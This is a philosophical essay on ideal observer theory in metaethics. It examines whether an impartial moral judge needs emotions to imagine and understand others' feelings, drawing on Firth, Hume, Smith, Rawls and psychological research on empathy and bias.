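# Does an Ideal Observer Need Emotions to Understand What Others Feel?

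## What is an ideal observer, and what must it imagine?

Ideal observer theory is a view in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. On this view, the truth of a moral claim depends on how an imaginary judge without ordinary people's ignorance, bias and inconsistency would react to the case. The American philosopher Roderick Firth gave the theory its best-known modern form in a 1952 paper, "Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer". In *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Ben-Moshe quotes its central claim that to call something right is to say that "any ideal observer would react to x in such and such a way" under certain conditions.

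Accepting the formula doesn't require believing that such an observer exists, because the formula is conditional, like the claim that a glass would break if someone dropped it. Firth remarked, though, that any plausible description of the observer would be "a partial description of God", and some later philosophers have followed that suggestion and replaced the hypothetical observer with an actual God.

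Part of the theory's appeal is that it lets moral opinions be correct or incorrect without mysterious moral facts that are independent of everybody's attitudes. Another part is that it explains why our sympathies come into play, and properly so, when we think about ethics. This second merit comes from a list by Richard Brandt, a contemporary of Firth's who criticised the theory and also adopted a version of it. Kawall (2006) reproduces the list in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*. The role of sympathy fits a little oddly with Firth's description of his observer as dispassionate.

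Philosophers can agree that right acts are the ones an ideal observer would approve of and still disagree about why. The observer may just be very good at detecting which acts are already right, so that its approval is evidence of rightness, or its approval may be what makes them right. Kawall explicitly defends ideal observer theory as the second view. The difference is like that between a poll and an election. A pollster who forgets to ask young people may predict the wrong winner. But if the law gives young people no vote, the count still settles who won, and anyone who objects has to object to the voting rules.

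The same distinction matters for an observer without feelings. If its reactions are only evidence of what is right, lacking feelings may be a handicap, but some other method of finding things out might make up for it. If its reactions constitute rightness, there is no independent standard to check them against. Whoever lists the observer's traits is then choosing the moral standard itself, so the list needs some care.

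### The conditions

Firth's observer meets six conditions.

1. It is omniscient about non-ethical facts. It knows everything that one can state without moral terms. Knowledge of right and wrong has to stay off the list, or the definition would go in a circle.
2. It is omnipercipient, Firth's own word: it can imagine all of those facts vividly and at the same time.
3. It is disinterested, with no stake in the case and no favourites among the people in it.
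4. It is dispassionate, or free of emotion, though readers disagree about whether this rules out all emotion or only emotions aimed at particular individuals.
5. It is consistent, and reacts in the same way to the same act whenever it considers it.
6. It is normal in other respects, which is to say otherwise like a human being.

Firth's ideal observer knows every fact, including facts nobody needs to judge a particular case, such as the geology of a distant planet when judging a burglary. Firth required omniscience because requiring knowledge of only "the relevant facts" would make his definition circular. On his theory, a fact is relevant to a case if knowing it would change an ideal observer's reaction.

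Brandt suggested a way round this. He counted a fact as relevant if becoming vividly aware of it would change the reaction of a disinterested, dispassionate and otherwise normal person. Firth replied with a case about a broken promise. If the observer knows that a man and a woman are not married but does not know that they are engaged, news that the man has married someone else will leave the observer unmoved by the broken promise, and facts about promising will look irrelevant when they plainly matter. In *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory*, Campbell (2018) offers a repair that seems to work. He runs Brandt's test over every possible ordering of the facts and counts a fact as relevant if removing it changes the reaction in at least one ordering. The word "vividly" in Brandt's proposal bears on the present topic because it makes imagination part of the test of which facts count.

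In his *Ethical Theory* (1959), Brandt offered a shorter definition: one thing is better than another if anyone who was fully informed about both, vividly imaginative, impartial, calm and otherwise normal would prefer it. This definition keeps vivid imagination but replaces omniscience with full information about the things being compared. It also replaces "dispassionate" with "in a calm frame of mind", which is much weaker, since a calm person can still feel pity.

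Later summaries describe the imaginative part differently. Taliaferro (2005), in *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics*, speaks of "an affective awareness" of the points of view of everyone involved. Kawall (2013), in *Ideal Observer Theories*, explains that theorists choose the observer's traits to remove common flaws in human judgement, and that these traits often include empathy. Imagining a situation is probably not the same as having affective awareness or empathy, because a person can picture a scene in great detail without being affected by it.

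### Why imagination has a line of its own

Suppose a judge must decide whether a government did wrong by exporting grain during a famine. The judge knows the casualty figures for every district, by month and by age. The judge also knows which families ate their seed corn, what starvation does to the body, and how many people would have lived if the ships had stayed in port. But the judge pictures none of this and knows the famine only as a set of facts.

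This judge seems to meet Firth's first condition, but most people would still hesitate to let the judge's reaction settle the matter. Firth's case for omnipercipience rests on that hesitation. In the passage Campbell quotes, Firth observes that we sometimes "disqualify ourselves as judges" because we cannot satisfactorily imagine some of the facts. He adds that moralists have blamed many crimes on a lack of imagination. Some think we fail to treat strangers like brothers largely because we cannot imagine a stranger's joys and sorrows as vividly as a sibling's. Firth concludes that the observer must have extraordinary powers of imagination. It must visualise all the actual facts, and the consequences of every possible act, "just as vividly as he would if he were actually perceiving them all".

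That standard is demanding, but it does not clearly require imagining feelings. A visitor to the famine district perceives swollen bellies and empty markets but does not perceive the hunger as the hungry do. An observer could therefore meet Firth's standard, taken literally, by imagining perfectly how the famine looks and sounds, though his remarks about joys and sorrows seem to ask for more. Campbell distinguishes imagining a thing from imagining what it is like for someone to undergo it. He finds the relevance of the first unclear but grants that the second seems important for moral understanding. The rest of this discussion takes the imaginative requirement in the second sense, so the observer must vividly imagine other people's experiences as well as know facts about them.

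It is debatable whether requiring imagination adds anything to requiring omniscience. Firth called the observer's imaginative powers "very closely related" to its omniscience. If there are facts about what starving is like that only imagination can reveal, then the famine judge is not omniscient, and the omniscience requirement already covers imagination. If there are no such facts, the judge knows everything and has some other defect, perhaps a failure to appreciate what it knows.

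Campbell thinks an ideal observer doesn't need omnipercipience. He gives the example of a friend who buys him beetroot chips, which he likes. The friend finds them repulsive and may never have imagined what it is like for Campbell to eat one. It is enough that the friend cares about Campbell and knows the chips will please him. In the same way, an observer who cares about everyone's welfare and knows how each act affects it can react as it should without imagining anyone's experience.

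This is persuasive about the friend but less so against Firth, because Campbell defines his observer as having an impartial care for the welfare of conscious creatures. Firth considered adding love and compassion to his own definition but left them out, because he thought their value to a judge lay in the knowledge and disinterestedness that go with them, which he had already listed. Campbell's observer therefore has a motive to respond to the facts, whereas Firth's needs some other way to get from the facts to a reaction, and vivid imagination is the obvious candidate. Even Campbell allows that caring about welfare probably requires having used some imagination in the past, and the friend presumably learned long ago what it is to enjoy a snack.

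### Ways of understanding a feeling

"Understanding what someone feels" can mean several things, which empathy researchers have had to distinguish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* covers most of the distinctions, though usage varies among writers.

Cognitive empathy is working out correctly, by any means, what another person feels. Someone who infers from a colleague's diagnosis of depression that she is sad has it. Affective empathy is feeling something like what another person feels because they feel it, while remaining aware that the feeling is a response to them. Without that awareness, it is emotional contagion, as when one newborn's crying sets off another's. Empathic concern, which many writers call sympathy, is caring about another person's welfare, with or without sharing their feelings. Knowledge of what it is like, a notion from the philosophy of mind, is the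 grasp of an experience that people usually get by having it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the funeral of a friend's child to show how these responses often occur together in one mourner. They can also occur separately, in different people at the same funeral. The undertaker sees that the father is numb, though other guests think he is calm, and quietly moves the line of guests along. This is cognitive empathy, and the undertaker may feel nothing. A cousin feels the mother's grief so strongly that she has to leave the room, so she has affective empathy but doesn't help anyone. A neighbour who has cooked for the family all week doesn't share their grief but badly wants things to go better for them, which is empathic concern. An old woman who buried her own child forty years ago knows what it is like, even if she is dry-eyed today and misjudges how this mother is taking it.

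The cousin's case is plausible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy and Sympathy in Ethics* offers a similar reading of the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a priest and a Levite cross the road to avoid a man whom robbers have beaten. Arguably, they felt his suffering but could not bear it, so they kept away. The Samaritan's distress turned into concern, and he stopped to help. If that reading is even possible, sharing every feeling in a case does not by itself make someone a good judge of it.

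### Three things feelings might be for

The question of whether an ideal observer needs emotions is therefore at least three questions, and a different answer to each is possible.

1. Does the observer need feelings to know what others feel?
2. Does it need them to imagine vividly what others feel?
3. Does it need them to react to what others feel, with approval or disapproval?

Much depends on what counts as knowing. Kawall points out that a person can predict a bat's reactions without taking up the bat's perspective or being able to echolocate. He is defending our ability to predict what an ideal observer would approve of, but his point applies equally to the observer's predictions about us. An observer could predict every human wince and sob without taking up our perspective, as the undertaker does on a smaller scale, and it would have full cognitive empathy. It is much harder to say whether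 it would also have the old woman's knowledge. Anyone who thinks that such knowledge consists of further facts will say that omniscience requires it.

The difficulty with imagining is knowing what makes an imagined feeling vivid. A vivid image of a red barn does not have to be red, but a vivid imagining of grief may have to include some grief. If it does, an observer that meets Firth's fourth condition by being free of all emotion fails his second. The word "need" is also ambiguous. The observer may need to have the feeling while judging, to have had it once, or only to be capable of having it. A retired sailor on dry land, for example, can imagine seasickness very well without feeling seasick at the time.

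Perfect knowledge and perfect imagination don't guarantee that an observer will react well. Campbell remarks that a vindictive observer might use its imaginative grasp of other people only to see better how to hurt them. He also revives Richard Henson's 1956 objection to Firth. Henson saw no reason to suppose that an observer with Firth's traits would, other things being equal, approve of people being happy rather than unhappy. The natural reply is that the observer is otherwise normal, and normal people do approve of others' happiness. But some people enjoy the misery of others, and psychopaths, as Campbell describes them, are indifferent to it. If any of them could meet the remaining conditions, they would count as ideal observers too. Firth's formula applies to *any* ideal observer, so if even one failed to disapprove of cruelty, the claim that cruelty is wrong would be false. Firth could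 insist that such people are not normal, but he would then have to explain which normal feelings the observer has to keep and how a dispassionate being can keep them.

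## How did Hume and Smith explain an impartial judge's grasp of feelings?

Two centuries before Firth, the Scottish philosophers David Hume and Adam Smith also explained moral judgement by the reactions of a well-placed onlooker. Their onlooker always had emotions, because they took approval and disapproval to be feelings that arise through what both men called sympathy. By sympathy they meant sharing another person's feeling, whether grief, joy or anger, which is closer to affective empathy than to concern, the word's usual meaning today.

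### Hume: from the idea of a feeling to the feeling

Hume's account, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), depends on his division of the mind's contents into impressions and ideas. Impressions are sensations and emotions as we have them, and ideas are the fainter copies we use in thinking and remembering. Hume holds that the two differ in liveliness but not in content, so an idea that became lively enough would turn into an impression.

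Sympathy is a change of that kind. Suppose Anna sees her friend Ben leave a doctor's surgery, pale and silent.

1. Anna perceives signs of Ben's feeling, such as his face, or its likely causes, such as the surgery door. She does not perceive the feeling itself.
2. Experience has taught her what usually goes with such signs, so she forms the idea of fear.
3. The idea becomes livelier because Ben is related to her. Hume thinks that each of us has a constant and very vivid awareness of ourselves, and that some of this vividness passes to whatever resembles us, is near us or has ties to us.
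4. The idea becomes lively enough to be an emotion, and Anna feels some fear herself.

The third step explains why sympathy is partial. If Ben were a stranger in another country, Anna could still work out that he was afraid, but she would feel much less of his fear.

### The general point of view

Hume derives moral approval from sympathy. As Ben-Moshe explains in *Hume's General Point of View*, a character trait such as generosity is useful or agreeable to the person who has it or to others. An onlooker shares their pleasure through sympathy, and this shared pleasure produces a feeling of approval.

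Hume saw two difficulties with basing moral approval on sympathy. The first is that sympathy weakens with distance, yet we approve of a stranger's honesty as much as a friend's. The second is what he called "virtue in rags". A generous man in prison may be unable to help anybody, so an onlooker has no actual benefit to take pleasure in, but we think just as well of him.

Hume answers both by saying that we judge character from a "general point of view". The onlooker sets aside personal interests and distance, and sympathises with the person being judged and the "narrow circle" around that person. To judge a schoolmaster who died long ago, we think of his pupils and colleagues. We also rely on general rules about a trait's usual effects, which is why we credit the prisoner for his generosity. Hume compares this to judging size: a distant house looks small, but we don't say it has shrunk. Sometimes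 we can't correct our feelings, but we at least correct what we say.

Firth and many others have read Hume as an early ideal observer theorist. Sayre-McCord (1994), in *On Why Hume's "General Point of View" Isn't Ideal–and Shouldn't Be*, rejects that reading. An ideal observer would know and respond to all the actual effects of someone's character on everybody, whereas Hume's onlooker considers the usual effects of such a character on a limited group.

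Sayre-McCord thinks the limits are an advantage because the standard is meant to settle conflicts between people who judge from their own positions. These conflicts need not come from selfishness. A mother may object to how another parent treats her son when that parent is acting out of sympathy for his own child. To settle such conflicts, people need a standpoint they can all take up, and nobody can take up the ideal observer's. Each side would have to guess how the ideal observer would react, and Sayre-McCord expects the guesses to repeat the original disagreement. He admits that this isn't conclusive, since everyone's best guess might be good enough.

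The obvious worry is about people outside the circle, since a slave trader might delight his family and business partners. Sayre-McCord replies on Hume's behalf that anyone who wants a wider standard has to explain why we should care about people for whom we have no sympathy or similar feeling. That puts the burden of proof on the critic, but it doesn't resolve the worry about the slaves. Ben-Moshe also collects several problems within the circle from Hume's commentators: its members may be biased, they may see only one side of the person, and different onlookers will still stand at different distances from them.

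### Smith: from the situation to the feeling

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Smith agrees that nobody perceives another person's feelings, but he gives imagination a larger role. If our brother is on the rack, we can never learn from our senses what he suffers. We have to imagine ourselves on the rack, and we then feel something weaker than his agony but "not altogether unlike" it.

Hume's onlooker typically infers another person's feeling from its signs, while Smith's starts from the other person's situation and arrives at a feeling of his own. Ben-Moshe's *Humanity, Empathy, and the Self* connects these accounts with the modern contrast between "contagion" and "projection" accounts of empathy, though "contagion" understates how much Hume's onlooker infers.

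Smith pointed out that seeing an emotion is often not enough to make us share it. When a man is shouting in the street and we don't know what provoked him, we are more likely to side with the people he is shouting at. When a stranger is wailing, we want to know what has happened, and we feel little until we find out. This is strong evidence against the idea that we catch emotions simply by seeing them in others. It is weaker evidence against Hume, who thought an onlooker could infer a feeling from its causes as well as from its signs.

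The onlooker then uses their own response to judge the other person's. If the two match, the onlooker regards the other's feeling as fitting, and for Smith, to approve of a feeling is to notice this match. Suppose a colleague rages for a week about a missing stapler. We imagine losing a stapler, feel only slightly annoyed, and disapprove of the colleague's rage because it is so much stronger. Smith says that he has no other way to judge: "of your resentment by my resentment, of your love by my love".

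Smith thinks the onlooker's shared feeling is weaker than the sufferer's, and somewhat different in kind, because onlookers always know they are only imagining themselves in the sufferer's place. The sufferer, who wants sympathy, tones down the feeling until others can go along with it. The two feelings "will never be unisons", but they can be in harmony, which Smith thinks is all society needs. His judge therefore never has to feel anyone's agony at full strength.

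The judge doesn't have to feel something every time. If we pass a stranger in deep distress and hear that his father has just died, we may be busy and feel almost nothing. We still approve of his grief, because we know from experience that we would share it if we stopped to think about his situation. Smith calls this "conditional sympathy".

### The imagined spectator

Ben-Moshe traces how Smith gets from ordinary onlookers to an impartial one. We learn to see our conduct as the people who judge us see it. Then we find out that they make mistakes, because they lack some of the facts or have a stake in the matter. This bothers us because we want to deserve approval as well as get it. In Ben-Moshe's example, a boy enjoys his mother's praise for a drawing until he realizes that she is praising his brother's work. Later he may also want the opinion of someone who isn't his mother. People who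 continue this way eventually imagine an onlooker who knows the facts, has no stake, and sees a dispute "with the eyes of a third person". Smith calls this figure the impartial spectator and identifies it with conscience.

Scholars dispute whether Smith's impartial spectator is an ideal observer. *Adam Smith's impartial spectator* presents the spectator as a normal person who has learned which emotional responses are proper, arguing that an all-knowing judge would not fit Smith's naturalistic account of morals. On either reading, the spectator responds with emotion.

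### Being in your place, and being you

Smith describes this use of imagination in two different ways. In the first chapter of Part I, he writes that we learn what others feel only "by conceiving what we ourselves should feel in the like situation". In Part VII (section III, chapter I), he answers the charge that sympathy is disguised selfishness. There he says that when he consoles you on the death of your only son, he considers what he would suffer if he were really you, rather than what he would suffer, with his own character and profession, if he had a son who died.

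Herold (2014), in *Perspective Taking and Moral Evaluation*, explains the difference with an example from the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare. A man who loves the trumpet wonders whether to practise at home. If he imagines himself next door with his own tastes, he imagines enjoying the music. To understand the problem, he has to imagine being his neighbour, who can't stand the sound.

An ideal observer seems to need the second kind of imagining. But if that imagining were complete, Smith's account of approval would fail. An onlooker who imagined being the man with the missing stapler, including having his temper, would imagine the same rage, and the two feelings would always match. The judge apparently has to imagine being the other person to find out what the feeling is, and then return to its own response to assess it. Smith doesn't separate these two steps, but it is hard to see how he could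 avoid doing so.

Smith describes cases in which an onlooker feels something the other person does not. A person who has lost their reason may laugh and sing, unaware that anything is wrong, while an onlooker feels anguish. The anguish can't be a copy of anything that person feels. Smith says it comes from imagining oneself in that condition while still regarding it with one's present reason, which he concedes is perhaps impossible. We also pity the dead for lying in a cold grave and being forgotten, though neither troubles them. Smith says we pity them only because we imagine "our own living souls in their inanimated bodies".

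Both responses, however vivid, misrepresent what the other person feels. But the anguish in the first case may still be justified, because losing one's reason is plausibly a misfortune even for someone who doesn't mind. Pity for the dead is harder to defend. Smith himself calls the imagining behind it an illusion, though a useful one, since the fear of death restrains people from injustice.

Correcting for projection can go wrong too. Smith says that a mother listening to her sick baby adds her own fears for the future to her idea of what the baby feels, and he is surely right. He then concludes that the baby feels only the uneasiness of the moment, "which can never be great". But the baby's pain could be severe even if the baby can't worry about the future.

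### Ben-Moshe's modest observer

Ben-Moshe wants to keep ideal observer theory but replace Firth's observer with Smith's spectator. He objects that Firth's observer is so remote from human sensibilities that we can't tell how it would react, or why its reactions should bind or motivate us. His "modest" observer still judges under hypothetical conditions, but people can work towards those conditions with the psychology they already have. It needs only impartiality, sympathy and enough knowledge of the facts.

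A spectator who grows out of a society may inherit its prejudices. In a slave society, a spectator could be fair among slaveholders but ignore the slaves' interests. Ben-Moshe therefore adds a second, universal spectator, who takes everyone affected into account. He thinks a slaveholder could come to adopt this spectator's view in stages. The slaveholder first learns more about the slaves and imagines himself in their situation. His idea of a fair onlooker then begins to include their interests, which makes it easier to imagine being one of them. Eventually, he sees their interests as equal to his own.

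Ben-Moshe's example is John Newton, an English slave-ship captain who became an abolitionist. In a 1788 essay, Newton used what he had seen while living among Africans to contradict the claim that they lacked finer feelings. He also described the voyage from the captives' perspective. Many had never seen the sea, and they often believed their buyers meant to eat them. Ben-Moshe doesn't claim Newton reached the universal standpoint, and he allows that Newton's conversion to Christianity in 1748 may explain part of the change. If sympathy changed Newton's views, it did so slowly, since the essay came forty years after his conversion.

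An impartial judge needs feelings on both Hume's view and Smith's. For Hume, approval is itself a feeling, so a judge who felt nothing could not approve or disapprove of anything. Such a judge might also be unable to identify Ben's fear, because Hume thinks that our simple ideas are copies of earlier impressions. In a later work, he remarks that a man of mild manners can form no idea of deep-rooted cruelty or revenge. For Smith, approval requires comparing one's own feeling with the other person's, and this judge would have no feeling of its own to compare.

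Hume's general rules and Smith's conditional sympathy both allow a judge to reach a verdict without feeling anything at the time, but they rely on feelings that the judge has had before or would have on reflection. A judge who had never felt anything could learn from other people that spectators approve of grief for a dead father, and could get many verdicts right. It would still be reporting other people's reactions, as a pollster does.

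This won't persuade anyone who denies that moral approval is a feeling. Ben-Moshe openly assumes that it is. He includes sympathy in the spectator because, on the sentimentalist view he shares with Smith, we already associate sympathy with moral judgement.

### Rawls: does sympathy merge people?

The American political philosopher John Rawls thought that a spectator could sympathise too well. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he describes an impartial spectator who takes on everyone's desires and organises them into "one coherent system of desire". The spectator then gives up smaller satisfactions for larger ones, as a sensible person does with their own desires. A person can reasonably put up with the dentist's drill for the sake of their own teeth, but this kind of trade is much less reasonable when one person bears the pain and somebody else gets the benefit. Rawls concluded that such a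 spectator ignores that people are separate.

Hare accepts a very similar procedure. Herold describes Hare's example of a trumpet player who weighs his wish to play against the wish he would have if he were in his neighbour's place and had his neighbour's tastes, and then acts on the stronger wish. Hare thinks this kind of moral reasoning leads to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences taken together.

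Ben-Moshe replies that Smith's spectator understands each person's interests from that person's own perspective and then compares them, rather than pooling their desires. Smith certainly didn't want the spectator to pool desires, since he says that a poor man must not steal from a rich one even if he would gain far more than the rich man would lose. But this doesn't explain how a sympathetic spectator avoids pooling them.

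Smith's comparison of life to a race gives a better answer. A runner may try as hard as he can to win, but if he knocks a rival down, the spectators share the rival's resentment toward him. They don't weigh his joy at winning against the rival's bruises. Resentment is felt on behalf of one person and against another, so spectators who share it have to distinguish between the two runners.

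## Can the observer be free of emotion and still imagine feelings vividly?

Suppose an ideal observer has to judge a husband who has beaten up a man he suspected of sleeping with his wife. To be omnipercipient, the observer must imagine the husband's jealousy, the other man's terror and the wife's dread as vividly as if it were perceiving them. It must also be dispassionate, and if imagining jealousy vividly means being jealous, no observer can meet both requirements.

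If Firth's conditions contradict each other, there couldn't be an ideal observer. This would be a serious problem for him because his formula concerns how any ideal observer *would* react. On the usual logic of conditionals, any claim about what an impossible being would do is true, so it would be true both that an ideal observer would approve of the beating and that it would disapprove.

### What Firth meant by "dispassionate"

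Firth required the observer to be dispassionate because we expect impartial judges to keep their emotions, as well as their interests, out of the verdict. He explained this by analogy with being disinterested. A disinterested observer can want children to be safe, but it can't care more about one child because that child is its own. In the same way, a dispassionate observer can't have emotions such as jealousy, self-love or personal hatred, which people feel towards particular individuals as such. It can be indignant at Jones for cheating a widow, as it would be at anyone who did so, but it can't hate him for being Jones.

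Other readers take "dispassionate" to mean free of all emotion, as it often does in ordinary speech. Rankin (2010), in *A Substantive Revision to Firth's Ideal Observer Theory*, treats it as the opposite of "passionate" and argues that the judge should be passionate instead. Jonathan Harrison seems to have read Firth the same way. Campbell reports that Harrison objected, in a 1956 commentary, that sympathy stirs passions in Adam Smith's spectator. This is an objection to Firth only if being dispassionate excludes such passions.

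Firth's examples support the narrow reading, and so does his remark about love and compassion. He left them out of his definition as unnecessary, but he denied that including them would be "a logical mistake". If his observer were already incapable of any emotion, giving it compassion would be a contradiction. Firth may have meant another mistake, such as circularity, but he could hardly have overlooked this contradiction.

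On the narrow reading, the observer can pity the man the husband beat. The husband is a harder case, because the observer has to imagine his jealousy without being able to feel jealous. Grief raises the same problem, since people grieve for a particular person. So whether Firth's conditions conflict depends on what happens in someone who imagines a feeling.

### Is imagining grief a way of grieving?

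If Hume is right, an imagined feeling becomes a real one when the imagining is vivid enough. On his account, the idea of grief differs from grief only in liveliness, and Firth wants the observer's imagination to be as lively as perception. An observer that met this standard would feel grief when it imagined grief. It would also feel the husband's jealousy at full strength, so it couldn't be dispassionate even in the narrow sense.

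But liveliness doesn't seem to distinguish grief from imagined grief. A father who is numb at his child's funeral is still grieving, while someone watching a film about a bereaved father may feel a great deal without grieving for anybody. The father believes that his child is dead and will still be grieving next month, whereas the viewer has no such belief and the feeling will pass within hours.

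In *The Indispensability of Empathy*, Vanderhoek (2016) describes a state between having a feeling and merely thinking about it. When he empathises with an angry friend, he imagines being in her circumstances with her beliefs, values and expectations. Some feature of the situation then looks offensive to him too, and he feels "an echo of her anger". This is close to Smith's view that an onlooker feels something weaker than the sufferer does.

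If imagining jealousy produces an echo of jealousy, that echo is itself a feeling, so an observer free of all emotion couldn't imagine the husband's jealousy vividly. An observer that is dispassionate only in the narrow sense could, because it can feel the echo without having a wife or rival of its own or wishing anyone harm. Similarly, an actor playing Othello can work himself into a jealous rage without suspecting his own wife.

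Perhaps vivid imagining doesn't require any feeling at the time. A widow who remarried long ago may be able to describe calmly and exactly how grief used to come over her suddenly in the supermarket. If that counts as vividly imagining grief, an observer could do it while feeling nothing. But the widow is drawing on grief she once had, which an observer incapable of emotion could not do. It is also doubtful that her calm description meets Firth's standard, since the grief itself was surely more vivid.

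The echo view fits ordinary experience best. If it is correct, Firth's conditions are compatible only on the narrow reading of "dispassionate", provided that the observer doesn't adopt the feelings it echoes as its own. Anyone who wants an observer without any emotion, as the broad reading requires, has to accept that it imagines less vividly or explain how it could imagine vividly without feeling.

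### Does feeling make people worse judges?

People who want a dispassionate judge usually reason that emotion distorts judgement. In 1995, the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues published two experiments on how empathy can lead people to act unfairly. In one, participants heard an interview with Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a fatal illness. She was on a charity's waiting list for an expensive drug that would make her life more comfortable. The participants didn't know that Sheri was fictional.

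The researchers asked some participants to imagine how Sheri felt and others to stay objective. They then offered everyone the chance to move her into the group that would get help immediately. They explained that moving her would make children above her on the list wait longer, and that those children were there because they had applied earlier, needed the drug more or had less time to live. Of the participants who had imagined Sheri's feelings, 73 per cent moved her up, compared with 33 per cent of those who had tried to stay objective.

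The experiment gives no reason to think that the imaginative requirement would lead Firth's observer to favour Sheri. Telling participants to imagine her feelings made them less fair, but they imagined only one child. Firth's observer would imagine every child on the list at the same time and just as vividly, including the ones who would have to wait longer because of Sheri.

In the other experiment, participants acted as supervisors and assigned workers to tasks. Those who had come to empathise with one of the workers were more likely to favour that worker. Yet the participants who did so agreed with the others that favouritism was less fair and less moral, so empathy had changed their actions but not their moral judgment. This is a problem for ideal observer theory if the theory relies on what the observer would prefer to happen, because empathy can distort that preference. It is less of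 a problem if the theory relies on moral approval, since empathy didn't distort these participants' approval.

The psychologist Paul Bloom and the philosopher Jesse Prinz have used findings like these to argue against relying on empathy in moral life. Kidder (2021), who defends empathy, sorts the evidence of bias into three kinds in *The Role of Empathy in Moral Inquiry*. People empathise more readily with members of their own group, with individuals than with large numbers, and with those who are nearby or in the news. One of Bloom's examples is the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut. So many people sent toys and money to this fairly affluent town that officials had to ask them to stop. Bloom points out that more schoolchildren died in shootings in Chicago that year, but people didn't send gifts there on the same scale.

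Prinz, in *Against Empathy*, also denies that moral judgement needs empathy. People can judge that tax evasion is wrong without picturing anyone it harms. When somebody wrongs us, we can object without empathising with ourselves. These examples show that a person can reach some moral judgements without empathising at the time. They are weaker evidence about a case like the famine, where the policy is wrong mostly because of what it does to people.

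Neither critic recommends a judge without feelings. Bloom wants to replace empathy with "rational compassion", and Prinz thinks that moral judgements involve emotions such as anger, disgust and guilt. Their arguments are a reason to keep the observer from sharing feelings selectively. Firth's narrow condition already partly prevents this, and his demand that the observer imagine everyone does more to prevent it.

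### Correcting empathy

Defenders of empathy mostly accept the evidence that it is biased, but argue that we can correct the bias. Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*, accept that our spontaneous empathy favours people close to us in space and time, but defend the empathy we can have on reflection. A donor who notices that she has been thinking only about Newtown can deliberately think about a family in Chicago. Kauppinen (2013), in *Empathy, Emotion Regulation, and Moral Judgment*, likewise defends empathic reactions people have learned to regulate. Churcher (2016), in *Can Empathy Be a Moral Resource?*, argues that Prinz dismisses Smith's impartial spectator too quickly, overlooking much of what Smith says about self-correction.

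Kidder tries to explain how the correction could work using the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory that the brain constructs emotions from concepts built up through experience. A woman who fell out of a tree as a child may feel fear on a balcony while her brother feels none, because they have learned different things about heights. If empathy draws on the same concepts, people can extend it through new experiences, art, and listening to people whose lives are unlike theirs. Listening matters most where direct experience isn't available, as when a man asks women about the discrimination they face as women.

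Kidder describes a 2002 experiment in which Johnson and colleagues had white participants read a statement from a remorseful defendant on trial for grand larceny. They asked some participants to imagine how the defendant felt, asked others to be objective, and gave the rest no instruction. Participants who imagined a Black defendant's feelings recommended milder punishments for him than those given no instruction. But they still recommended harsher punishments for Black defendants than for white ones. Kidder has a long education in mind, not a sentence of instruction, so this is weak evidence against him, but it does show that trying to empathise doesn't by itself make people impartial.

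Correcting empathy raises a more general difficulty. To know that Sheri's claim isn't stronger than the other children's, we need some standard other than our feelings about Sheri. Critics can say that we should apply this standard directly and forget about empathy. Defenders can reply that a rule of counting everyone equally doesn't tell us how bad each child's situation is, and that empathy may help us to appreciate this. The rule and empathy could then do different jobs. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025) offer some support for this in *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*. They compared ordinary controls with effective altruists, who try to work out how to help others most, and with people who had donated an organ to a stranger. Their results suggest that reasoning and empathy can work together against favouring one's own group, but such comparisons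 can't establish that empathy caused anyone's generosity.

An ideal observer has less bias to correct than we do. It has no group of its own to favour, and it learns of the murders in Chicago as soon as it learns of the school shooting in Newtown. Evidence that ordinary people empathise unfairly is a good reason for them to be careful, but a weak reason to deprive the observer of feelings.

### Could an unfeeling observer approve of anything?

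Firth's formula doesn't specify the kind of reaction. C. D. Broad, a Cambridge philosopher who discussed a similar theory in the 1940s, specified an emotional one. Campbell quotes his version, on which an act is right if it would evoke "a moral pro-emotion" in anyone who contemplated it. An observer without emotions would have no such reaction to anything. If its reactions determine what is right and wrong, then no act is either, including feeding the hungry or starving them.

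Brandt's version avoids this result because his observer prefers one thing to another, and preferring doesn't obviously require emotion. Someone who finds both candidates in a local election equally dull can still prefer one of them. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt explained the good as what it would be rational to desire after "cognitive psychotherapy", meaning repeatedly and vividly confronting one's desires with the relevant information. A smoker who did this might lose the desire to smoke. The process requires vivid representation, but the resulting desire may or may not come with much feeling.

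But the process starts with desires that the person already has. The smoker stops wanting cigarettes partly because he wants to go on living. An observer that started with no desires could go over the facts of the famine any number of times without coming to prefer that the grain ships stay in port. On Brandt's reading, then, an observer without emotions can react, but only if it starts with some desires.

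Rankin wants the judge to be passionate because passion gives the judge a motive to act and because it keeps moral decisions within human grasp. The first reason isn't convincing as it stands, because an ideal observer only has to react, and the people who consult it do the acting. The second reason is better. It is close to Ben-Moshe's complaint that Firth's observer is too remote for us to know how it would react, and an observer with no emotions would be even more remote.

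Rankin presents this as a revision of Harrison's theory that right acts are those that get an ideal moral *reaction*, whoever has it. According to Rankin, Harrison required whoever has this reaction to be dispassionate, which is odd if he had criticised Firth for requiring the same thing. Harrison may have changed his mind, or he may have meant that the judge should be free of personal bias but not of the passions that come from sympathy. The narrow reading of Firth's condition allows a judge to have those passions.

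### Normal people, sadists and psychopaths

Even if the observer can react, nothing on Firth's list makes it favour happiness over unhappiness, as Henson objects. Having no stake in the case may even make it less likely to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on impartiality points out that people who define an impartial agent by the preferences and emotions it lacks often risk describing an indifferent one.

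Firth's other conditions pose a problem for the natural reply that the observer is otherwise normal and so likes others to be happy. A sadist who enjoys everyone's suffering equally, including his friends', has no favourites and hates nobody in particular. He is therefore disinterested and, in the narrow sense, dispassionate, and only the requirement that the observer be otherwise normal excludes him.

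The broad reading would remove the sadist's pleasure, but also everybody's pity. The resulting observer sounds a lot like Campbell's indifferent psychopath. Someone who adopts this reading can't use the word "normal" to exclude psychopaths for being unmoved, because the dispassionate observer is unmoved too. They would have to say that the observer keeps normal preferences without normal emotions, and explain what those preferences are.

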